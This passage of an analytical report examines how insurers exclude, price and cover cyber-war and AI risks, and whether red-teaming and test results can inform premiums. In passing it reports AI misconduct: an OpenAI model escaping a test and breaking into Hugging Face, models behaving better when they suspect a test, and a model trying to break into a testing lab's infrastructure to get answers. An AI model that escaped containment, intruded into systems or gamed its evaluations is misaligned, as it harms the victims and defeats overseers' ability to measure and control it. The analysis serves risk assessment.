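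Infrastructure exclusions also affect companies differently. The Lloyd's Market Association notes that the version from the broker Marsh does not apply to infrastructure the insured company controls. Unless a war exclusion also applies, a power company could therefore still be covered when an attack disables its grid, while the factories it supplies are not.

### Can private insurers pay for state attacks?

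Insurers defend war exclusions by arguing that no private company could pay for the losses. A state may attack to disrupt another country, and Lloyd's argues in its 2024 bulletin that such attacks may be designed to cause systemic failures. In the models that Guy Carpenter compared, insured cyber losses in a 1-in-200 year already exceed the roughly $15 billion that insurers collect worldwide in annual cyber premiums. An insurer that promised more than it could pay would also give its customers a false sense of security.

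The argument is convincing for an attack that shuts down a country's banks or power, but much weaker for No. 1, which excludes even the theft of one company's files. Lloyd's accepts that some state attacks pose no systemic risk and that some systemic risks don't come from states. A criminal worm could do as much damage as a state's, but an exclusion that depends on attributing the attack to a state would leave the insurer to pay for it. An insurer worried about its total losses could instead cap what it pays for any widespread event.

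Some insurers now sell limited cover for state cyberattacks. *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* (Recamara, 2026) describes a policy that the Lloyd's insurers Antares and Canopius developed for power, water and gas companies. The policy explicitly covers hostile activity by states, so payment should depend less on disputes about who carried out an attack. It limits payouts both for each customer and for all customers together. In August 2026, Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported that other insurers were also selling such cover again. A separate premium for state attacks would be more informative than a general cyber premium that excludes them, though it would still include a large charge for capital and would not reflect losses above the limits.

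The main complaint from customers with ordinary policies is that they cannot tell what their policies cover. Lloyd's said clear wording would let insurers price the risk properly and would reduce disputes. *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022) reported that some observers expected more disputes, because it is so difficult to attribute attacks. *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (Allens, 2022) warned that a company in an essential industry might find its cover useless after a large attack. Small businesses are less able to judge their cover because most have never read the clause, according to *State-backed cyber attacks, AI and proposal form challenges* (Insurance Business).

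Uncertain wording also makes the premium harder to interpret. In the Merck ruling, the judges cited an earlier decision that insurers should expect courts to read exclusions narrowly and "should have calculated their premiums accordingly". Each firm in the opening example faces $30,000 in expected losses from state attacks. If an insurer thinks a court would reject its war exclusion one time in three, it should still charge for $10,000 of those losses, plus the cost of capital. If the insurer later became certain that courts would enforce the exclusion, it could drop that charge. The premium would fall because of a change in the law, even though states were just as likely to attack.

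Some syndicates objected to Y5381 because rivals outside Lloyd's did not have to follow it, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). A lower price might mean that a Lloyd's syndicate covers less, or that a rival estimates the risk as lower or wants more business. Cyber prices fell after the new exclusions took effect in 2023, but competition was pushing them down at the same time, and many policies already had some form of war exclusion. The published price averages do not show how much of the fall, if any, came from the new wording.

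### A federal backstop

If private insurers cannot pay for the worst attacks, the government could promise to pay losses above a certain level. The United States already has such a backstop for terrorism, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The program reimburses insurers for part of their losses from attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism.

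The programme fits cyberattacks poorly. Recamara explains that the Treasury can certify only a violent or coercive attack, so a state could disable a pipeline and cause enormous economic losses without triggering the backstop. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly pointed this out. Snape (2026), in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop*, raises a second problem, which is that the programme shares only insurers' losses and so pays nothing for an attack that their policies exclude.

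Supporters of a cyber backstop can argue that insurers would drop some exclusions if the government capped their losses. Taxpayers would then bear the largest losses, and firms might have less reason to prepare for them. If the government charged nothing for the backstop, insurers would have no reason to include losses above the cap in their premiums. If it charged a fee, officials would have to set it with the same lack of data that insurers face.

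The National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 committed the federal government to assess whether a cyber backstop was needed. The Treasury was still consulting three years later, when it asked for public comment on whether to change the terrorism insurance programme to deal better with cyber losses. In June 2026, the House passed a bill that would extend the programme through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own version on 28 September. Both would extend the programme by seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House planned to vote on terrorism insurance again on 8 December, according to a schedule published by Newsroom America.

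## What insurers cover and exclude for AI in 2026

Most business insurance policies in force use wording that predates generative AI. They neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an AI loss may fall under silent cover, as losses from NotPetya did in property insurance. Some insurers are now ending the ambiguity by excluding AI, and others by selling explicit cover. Nearly all of this concerns businesses that use AI, such as a shop with a chatbot or a bank that screens mortgage applications. The frontier developers that supply the models have much larger potential losses, and insurers have sold them comparatively little cover.

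### Exclusions for businesses that use AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Since January 2026 it has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), these exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. If a hardware shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the resulting gas poisoned the customer, the shop's general liability policy would probably pay for the injury unless it contained the exclusion.

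The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for some of its specialist policies. It applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Hinton adds that it extends to staff training, dealings with suppliers and public statements about AI. If investors sued an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI could do, the insurer would not have to pay.

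The word "alleged" lets this exclusion remove more than AI risk. A client might sue an accountant over a mistaken tax return and claim the accountant used a chatbot. Insurers have covered mistaken tax returns for decades, but under this wording the insurer could refuse to pay even if the accountant made the mistake unaided. If the insurer lowered its price to reflect the exclusion, the discount would partly reflect the risk of ordinary professional mistakes and so overstate the risk from AI.

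Licensed insurers need state regulators to accept new policy wording. In April 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026.

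An insurer that gets approval for an exclusion might never use it. AIG filed some exclusions and then told the Financial Times that it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. The approval rate therefore shows that regulators seldom object, but not how many businesses have lost cover.

In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, describes a rising number of filings to use the ISO wording. ISO confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*,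 2026). Marsh has a commercial interest because it arranges cover, but customers already have reason to be confused.

### What RAND found in the filings

In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky, who led the main study of cyber insurance filings, and Celine Robinson published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* at RAND, a research organisation. According to Hinton, they read insurers' filings together with databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. They found that some insurers exclude AI and some explicitly cover it, but the largest group does neither. The same insurer may exclude AI in one product and not mention it in another.

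Romanosky and Robinson identified the insurers with exclusions directly from filings, but they inferred the silent group by elimination. They also had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but that figure doesn't show how common the exclusions are, because an insurer can use the standard form without the optional exclusion.

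Customers with silent policies may be paid, but they may have to go to court first, as Merck did. The outcome could depend on how an old policy defines "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover damage done by the company's own AI agent. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test in July 2026 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs then advised them to check how their policies define "user".

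When a policy is silent on AI, its premium also contains little information about AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". In a July report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents falls under silent cover. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if businesses worry about the gap, but its estimate agrees with Lockton Re's and RAND's findings.

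CSIS describes a more complete retreat by insurers than RAND does. It relies partly on a Geneva Association chart showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI loss. Of the 112 combinations, the chart marks 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. But many of those 90 are losses that the policy wouldn't cover even if AI weren't involved. For example, employment practices insurance covers discrimination by an AI hiring tool, so nobody would expect a product liability policy to cover it too. A business needs at least one of its policies to pay, and RAND says that for much of the market nobody knows yet whether one would.

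### AI policies on sale

A small group of insurers does sell explicit cover. The table draws on CSIS and Hinton.

| Seller | What the cover pays for | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI that performs worse than agreed, and losses from bias, false outputs or infringement | Open to users and developers of AI |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
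| AIUC | AI losses under a standalone policy | Up to $50 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium and large companies that use it |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of others' data, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for firms with their own generative AI models |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | An addition to an existing policy |
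| CFC | AI losses under seven existing kinds of policy | Explicit wording since June 2026 |

These insurers can sometimes examine the risk more directly than cyber insurers do. Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. It agrees a target with the customer, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the system misses the target. In one case it evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance. Armilla builds its own datasets to measure AI risk and looks at the specific product and how the customer will use it, according to WTW's *Unveiling the quasi regulatory landscape* (2025). Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how an applicant governs its AI, which is closer to the old cyber questionnaire.

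If an insurer tests a firm's AI tool, the premium can contain real information about that firm's risk without the insurer waiting years for claims. Suppose an insurer runs a screening tool on 10,000 representative past applications and it makes 200 mistakes. The tool's error rate is then very likely between 1.7% and 2.3%, and the insurer can charge more to cover a tool that makes twice as many mistakes. But the same test would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses, and it could miss one that occurs only when somebody deliberately provokes it.

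AXA XL's terms suggest how much insurers depend on access to the AI system. Its addition does not cover a company that only subscribes to ChatGPT, which cannot let the insurer inspect training data and controls as a company running its own generative model can. Most businesses that use AI rely on somebody else's model, and they find the cover hardest to get.

The limits are also small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. AIUC has estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Covering that amount would take full payouts from 2,000 of AIUC's largest policies. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

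### Generative AI and the criteria of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses, such as whether they occur at random and how often. Two concern whether insurers can charge enough and offer limits that customers find useful. The last two concern whether the cover is legal and acceptable as public policy. The Geneva Association applied all nine to generative AI in an October 2025 report.

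Its summary identifies three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what insurers and their customers know. The maximum loss is very large because one flawed AI system could disrupt many services at once. To show why the average is a problem, CSIS lists losses ranging from the C$812 Air Canada owed after its chatbot misled a passenger to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors over copyright. The range is this wide partly because the list combines different kinds of events. An insurer would price a chatbot's mistakes separately from the use of pirated books in training, just as it prices minor car accidents separately from factory fires.

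Insurers' lack of information is harder to fix by dividing risks into narrower groups. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in mid-2025 and found that their answers mostly reflected opinion, because insurers collected little data on how customers used AI. Insurers know even less about the most capable models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate these models, because developers restrict access to some of them and the models have become too capable for many public tests to measure.

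Existing records mostly cover harms other than catastrophes. In one database that Romanosky and Robinson used, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. In another, 599 of 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes. As Hinton points out, most documented harm therefore differs in kind from what most plaintiffs sue over. An insurer could use the lawsuits to price copyright cover and might learn something about fraud from the incidents, but neither set would help much in estimating the chance that a model disables a power grid.

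The Geneva Association calls its ratings "inherently subjective". It judges older forms of AI, which make predictions or sort data within a narrow task, to be much more insurable than generative AI. A risk can fail a criterion and still be insured. Cyber insurance had similar problems at the start but grew into a large market. A policy limit also protects the insurer when the maximum loss is enormous, although victims bear any loss above the limit.

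Businesses that use AI seem to want insurance for it. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 firms in six countries, and over 90% said they would value insurance for generative AI. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though the association considers that surprisingly high and advises caution. More than 60% of the medium-sized and larger firms thought their existing policies already covered such risks, but many policies don't mention AI, so some of these firms are probably wrong. Firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more eager to buy insurance, which may be a sign of adverse selection.

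### What frontier developers have

The most specific figure for an AI developer's cover comes from *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Financial Times, October 2025). People familiar with OpenAI's policy said the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with help from the broker Aon. Another person said the amount was much lower. All of them agreed that it fell far short of what OpenAI might owe in the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against it. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe.

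Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the newspaper that insurers did not "yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide models. He thought they could afford a large loss at one customer, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by an AI provider's mistake.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored insuring themselves through captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure, although OpenAI told the Financial Times that it did not have one. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. The economics site EconoFact reports that AI companies have also considered setting aside investors' money for claims. A captive can make a company save for a bad year, but outsiders can learn little about danger from the premium. If a developer pays its captive $100 million, the money stays within the same group, and neither side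 has much reason to bargain over the price. An outside reinsurer that took on part of the captive's risk would have more reason to bargain, so its price would be more informative.

Developers also pass some losses to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. It would have to claim the other $4.8 million from its own insurer, whose policy may exclude AI or not mention it. Developers make an exception for intellectual property claims against their customers. The terms don't bind people who never agreed to them, so bystanders hurt in a catastrophe could still sue the developer.

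On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company questions whether insurers have the expertise as well as the money, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

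Companies list dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, so the warning concerns how large a loss could be, not how likely it is. But the filing also discloses that insurance did not fully pay for a much more ordinary loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

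### Catastrophic risk in a voluntary market

When buying and selling insurance is voluntary, most catastrophic AI risk stays unpriced with developers and their potential victims. Insurers sell policies with modest limits for losses they can test or compare with older kinds of claim. They exclude some of the remaining risk and carry some without charging for it, through "silent" policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI.

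Developers have limited reason to buy more coverage. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It would gain nothing by paying to insure the second $50 billion, because that loss would fall on other people. Even if insurers had unlimited capital, developers buying voluntarily would probably leave much of the harm from a catastrophe uninsured.

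The shortage of cover does not show that insurers consider a catastrophe likely. American lawsuits over generative AI more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS, and an insurer worried about copyright and defamation claims might file the same exclusion as one worried about a disabled power grid. Others may refuse cover because the odds are unclear, as some insurance professionals said they would in a survey by Kunreuther and colleagues.

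## Does the cyber experience apply to AI catastrophe?

A law that required developers to insure against catastrophe would make insurers quote a price for a risk they now mostly avoid. That price would be informative only if AI insurers could judge their customers better than cyber insurers have. Schwarcz and Wolff, professors of law and of cybersecurity policy, expect them to do worse. Their argument has five steps:

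1. Cyber premiums barely reflect how well a company protects itself.
2. The causes are poor data on losses, the cost of assessing a company's security, uncertainty about which safeguards work, and losses that strike many customers at once.
3. AI has the same four problems, and most of them are worse.
4. AI insurers will therefore price by proxies such as revenue and sector, and will exclude or cap the largest losses.
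5. Premiums will therefore give developers little reason to make AI safer, so governments need to set rules in advance.

Their conclusion is about safety, not about how informative premiums are. An insurer that makes every customer adopt the same safeguard may prevent accidents without making its prices more informative. This distinction matters for the replies, most of which come from Trout, who did the research before joining AIUC, the AI insurance firm where he now works. He mainly defends insurance as a way to reduce harm, and some of his replies are little help to anyone trying to infer danger from a premium.

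Three of the four causes (poor data, costly assessment and unclear best practice) explain why insurers can't tell a careful firm from a careless one. The fourth, correlated losses, explains the exclusions and caps. An insurer that knew every customer's security perfectly would still limit what it paid for a cloud failure. Better assessment of AI developers could therefore make their premiums match their risk more closely without removing the exclusions.

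### How far the problems were peculiar to cyber

Trout disputes the bleak picture of cyber insurance itself. He cites continuous scanning, agreed minimum controls, and the results of the insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies. Between 2015 and 2017, even the worst hit of these insurers rarely had loss ratios above about 130%, and they usually recovered within a year or two. But Trout accepts that exclusions and sublimits helped to produce these results, and that good overall results are weak evidence that insurers priced each customer correctly. His evidence therefore doesn't refute the first step of the sceptics' argument, which concerns firm-level information.

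Trout has a stronger case on the cost of assessment. An insurer that collects $20,000 from a customer cannot spend much on inspecting it. Insurers told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention than others. The low end of the prices he was quoted for frontier developers was 6% of the limit. At that price, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million a year. A $1 million technical inspection would cost one-eighteenth of that premium, but fifty times what the $20,000 customer pays.

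Even insurers with enough money for inspections would face other obstacles. If several insurers competed for a few very valuable customers, a developer could still favour the one that asked the fewest questions. Trout also concedes that almost all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry, so an insurer would have to hire or borrow inspectors from the companies they would inspect.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because explicit AI cover will start small and grow, as cyber cover did. They may well be right about growth. But cyber insurance became a large business while its prices stayed crude, so a large AI insurance market would not show that Schwarcz and Wolff were wrong about pricing.

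### Test results in place of claims

Companies have little reason to publicize AI failures, and Schwarcz and Wolff add that outsiders sometimes cannot report them properly. If a criminal uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved, and even the developer may not know. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its agent had broken into Hugging Face.

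Trout calls the lack of loss data a distraction, since every new risk starts without any. He thinks AI insurers are better placed than the first nuclear insurers were, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI model to see how it fails, a practice called red-teaming that is impossible with a working reactor. Trout and colleagues would have insurers treat test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" and charge more for systems that do badly.

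To price a catastrophe this way, an insurer would have to combine test results with guesses. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use a developer's model for a biological attack, the model's safeguards fail against 2% of them, and 1% of the groups that get through cause a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 10 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.2%. Red-teaming can measure the 2%, but not how many groups will try, and it helps little in estimating the 1%. If experts' guesses for the number of groups ranged from one to a hundred, the estimate would range from 0.02% to 2%.

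The same test is much more useful for comparing developers. If a rival's safeguards fail 4% of the time, its model is twice as dangerous on these assumptions, whatever the other two numbers are. The real ratio would probably be higher, because attackers would prefer the weaker model. Stress-testing could therefore let AI premiums reflect differences in risk between firms, which cyber premiums mostly fail to do, but the overall price level would still be largely a matter of judgement.

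### Models that notice the test

That advantage depends on the model behaving the same way in the test as it would in use. An AI model might act differently when it is tested, unlike an unpatched server when a company scans it. During safety tests, some models have produced text expressing suspicion that they were being tested.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave better, but if it does, an insurer could greatly underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 95% of tests, the insurer will measure a rate of about 0.2%. If it is suspicious in only 10% of real tasks, the true rate is about 1.8%, roughly nine times as high. The insurer could also rank developers wrongly, since a developer whose model was better at recognizing tests would look safer and pay less. Trout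 expects AI insurers to have less trouble than cyber insurers with opponents who adapt, but he makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators, and pricing that exception matters a great deal for catastrophe cover.

Tests can still reveal serious problems. According to Porcaro, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that a model had tried to break into its testing infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task. The data known to have been taken in OpenAI's incident that month were also answers to a hacking benchmark. An insurer who saw such a test result would have had good reason to ask any developer how it isolated its models during testing, even if the insurer could not turn the result into a probability.

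Test results also go out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy. New abilities can also appear mid-policy. They note that in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own.

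If the danger grew in proportion to task length, the average danger over the policy year would be about 3.4 times what it was on the first day. Nobody has shown that it grows that way, and better safeguards could offset some of the increase. Still, an insurer that fixed its price for a year would have to charge for the risk from models that did not exist yet. Trout proposes testing and monitoring throughout the policy. That would help if the contract also let the insurer change the price or withdraw cover when a developer released a new model.

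A model can become riskier even if it doesn't change. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) places AI agents on a continuum of autonomy and delegated authority. A model that passed its tests when it only drafted emails could do far more damage once customers let it move money or run industrial equipment, so the developer's insurer would need to know how much authority customers had given it.

### Conditions instead of fine pricing

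Insurers can require a safeguard even when they cannot put a price on it. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would know which safeguards to require. They see little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and red-teaming. They also fear that insurers will settle for symbolic safeguards that look good in court. Their objection seems stronger for catastrophes than for everyday failures. An insurer can learn from claims whether a defence against prompt injection reduces fraud, but it may never get a claim that shows whether a safeguard stops a model from escaping human control.

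Every developer that meets an insurer's conditions can pay the same rate, so the price no longer shows how those developers differ, as happened with multi-factor authentication in cyber insurance. With so few developers, outsiders might learn more from a refusal than from the price. If an insurer covered four of them and turned down the fifth, people would want to know why. If insurance were mandatory, however, a refusal could close the company, and Trout himself describes halting AI development for lack of insurance as a pyrrhic victory. An insurer under pressure to keep a developer in business might relax its conditions, and outsiders would see only that all five had cover.

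### Charging for activity

Trout's fallback argument is that even if insurers fail to measure how careful developers are at all, premiums that rise with developers' activity would still slow a reckless race among them.

The table shows how this could work for two developers that an insurer cannot tell apart. Each product launch has some chance of causing a $2 billion insured loss. The insurer charges each developer the average expected loss, with no loading.

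| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss per launch | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Expected loss per launch | $2 million | $6 million |
| Charge per launch | $4 million | $4 million |
| If a launch would earn $3 million | Cancels | Cancels |
| If a launch would earn $5 million | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Suppose that without insurance neither developer would take the loss into account, and both would go ahead with the $3 million launch. The charge stops both. Stopping the careless developer saves society $3 million on average, because the launch would have earned $3 million and done $6 million of damage. Stopping the careful one costs society $1 million on average. The crude premium therefore does some good, but it does not stop the careless developer's $5 million launch, which should not go ahead either.

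If both developers made the same number of launches, the insurer's total charges would equal its expected losses. Yet a developer that cut its risk from 0.3% to 0.1% would save nothing, and an outsider comparing the two premiums would learn only which company launched more. Accepting Trout's argument about activity therefore means accepting nearly everything the sceptics claim about firm-level information. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist hope that insurance will reward safer AI practice and punish recklessness, as it did among builders in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, but pricing by activity alone would not do this.

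Trout suspects that the developer most willing to race ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. If he is right, a flat charge per launch would be too low for that company.

Insurers would also need a measure of activity that tracks the risk of catastrophe. Trout mentions company size, deployment scale and sector, which all describe products in use, but OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. Under these measures, a developer could run its most dangerous model only internally, with no revenue from it, and its premium would not rise. Computing power might be a better measure, but then compute-heavy safety tests would also raise the premium.

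If premiums do little for safety, Schwarcz and Wolff's case for rules set in advance becomes stronger, although they accept that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers, a point Trout raises against them. But some rules require less knowledge than setting a premium does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and nobody has to calculate a probability to enforce that. Both sides welcome the law. It would also give insurers information they lack, so supporting rules doesn't necessarily mean opposing insurance. The law does little to create demand for cover, however, because it caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

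### How AI losses accumulate

Cyber insurers worry that losses can pile up through shared software and shared clouds. In a RAND report, Romanosky and Robinson identify ways AI losses can also pile up, including those below, and Hinton compares them with cyber.

| Mechanism | What happens | Where many of the claims would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Universal attack | One method defeats many AI systems at once | Policies of several developers and their customers |
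| Common model dependency | A failure at one supplier spreads to everyone who uses its model | Policies of the businesses that use it |
| Force multiplier | AI makes familiar cyberattacks faster or more effective | Cyber policies of the victims |
| Legal shock | A ruling makes a widespread practice grounds for lawsuits | Liability policies across the industry |

A universal attack would make premiums less informative about each developer's risk. Suppose one insurer covers five developers for $2 billion each, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a full claim. If the risks are independent, the insurer needs enough to pay one claim, since two in a year would happen only about once in a thousand years. If capital costs 10% a year, each developer pays about $58 million, of which $20 million is expected loss. If the 1% comes instead from a single weakness that all five models share, the insurer must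 be ready to pay $10 billion, and each premium rises to about $218 million even though no developer has become more dangerous.

Insurers that cover thousands of businesses using models from the same three developers face the same problem of correlated losses as with a shared cloud provider, and their prices mix each customer's risk with the developer's. A policy for the developer would put the shared source of risk in one contract. In Böhme and Kataria's terms, correlation across firms would become correlation within a firm, which is easier to insure. The premium for that policy would be the best indicator of the model's risk, but the policy would cover only losses for which the developer is liable. Terms like OpenAI's, which limit what it owes customers to a year of fees, would exclude most of the customers' own losses.

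Developers' premiums would also mostly leave out losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The risk-modelling company CyberCube says the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw is collapsing from months to hours. If this causes more breaches, cyber premiums should rise, but they would also rise if there were more criminals. The developer's insurer would have no claims to pay, and no reason to charge for them, unless victims could show that a particular model had helped and that its developer was liable.

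A legal shock affects the price without any change in the technology. Hinton explains that such shocks are hard to price because of the delay between the practice and the ruling. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem when they could not predict how courts would read war exclusions. Liability matters even more in catastrophe cover for a developer, because most of the harm would fall on third parties, and the insurer pays only if the law holds the developer responsible. A court decision that narrowed developers' liability could halve the premium even if the chance of a disaster stayed the same.

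Schwarcz and Wolff mention two ways AI risk differs from cyber risk. The first is that cyber incidents are almost always deliberate, while AI can also cause harm by accident, and accidents are easier to predict from past records. They think the pace of change removes most of this advantage for AI insurers outside narrow, established uses. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, so premiums would probably reflect the risk of malfunctions better than the risk of attacks. The second difference is that AI risk is spread over many kinds of policy, which makes it harder for insurers to build expertise, though a separate catastrophe policy for developers would largely avoid this problem.

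### Five customers and perhaps no claims

A cyber insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a claim, should expect about 200 claims a year. If the true chance is 3%, it will get about 300, far more than bad luck could explain, and it can correct its prices within a year or so. An insurer covering five AI developers, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim, should expect one claim in 20 years. It would need about 60 years without a claim before the evidence favoured a 1% chance over a 2% chance by 20 to 1. With so few customers, the insurer can afford to inspect each one and learn more about its risk, but it has too few claims to check whether its prices are right overall.

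In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026), a co-founder of AIUC, proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurance company they would own together, and review each other's incidents. Rivals would understand an incident better than an ordinary insurer could. But they would also gain the most from one another's technical secrets, so members might tell the mutual less than they would tell an outsider.

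Without claims, insurers of AI catastrophe also lack even the poor feedback that cyber insurers get from small losses. Near misses could replace some of it, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool records of them. Escapes from test environments seem more relevant to a loss of control than the copyright suits and deepfakes that fill existing records. If four escapes happened each year and one in a thousand led to catastrophe, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be about 0.4%. Counting escapes would show whether they were becoming more frequent, but the one-in-a-thousand figure would still be a guess.

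Trout argues that the lack of claims supports his case. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and waiting for data. They cannot do that when the first claim might bankrupt them, so they have to study the causes of a disaster beforehand. His examples suggest that this works when insurers know what to look for. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not realized how exposed they were and lost heavily.

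Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers had to price the same scenario, the spread of their prices would show how much they disagreed, which a single premium cannot do. But they could all be wrong in the same direction, as cyber insurers were about ransomware, and there might be no run of claims to reveal the error. Trout's main evidence that insurers can set a sound price under these conditions is nuclear power, where they also had few customers and hardly any losses to learn from.

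## Nuclear liability insurance: a compulsory premium set with few losses

American insurers began covering nuclear power plants in 1957, and plant operators have had to buy this coverage ever since. If the insurers priced it accurately, insurers of AI risk might be able to do the same.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover the full cost of a disaster. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act* that the law was meant to make money available to victims and remove a barrier to private investment. The Act requires operators to carry liability insurance and channels liability to them, so victims can claim on the operator's policy even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.

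The Act also caps liability. The original cap was $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government the rest (Wood, 1981, *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*). Today each site must have $500 million of private cover, according to *Nuclear Insurance*, a page from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute a set amount per reactor, which the American Nuclear Society says they would pay in annual instalments. The two tiers together provide more than $16 billion.

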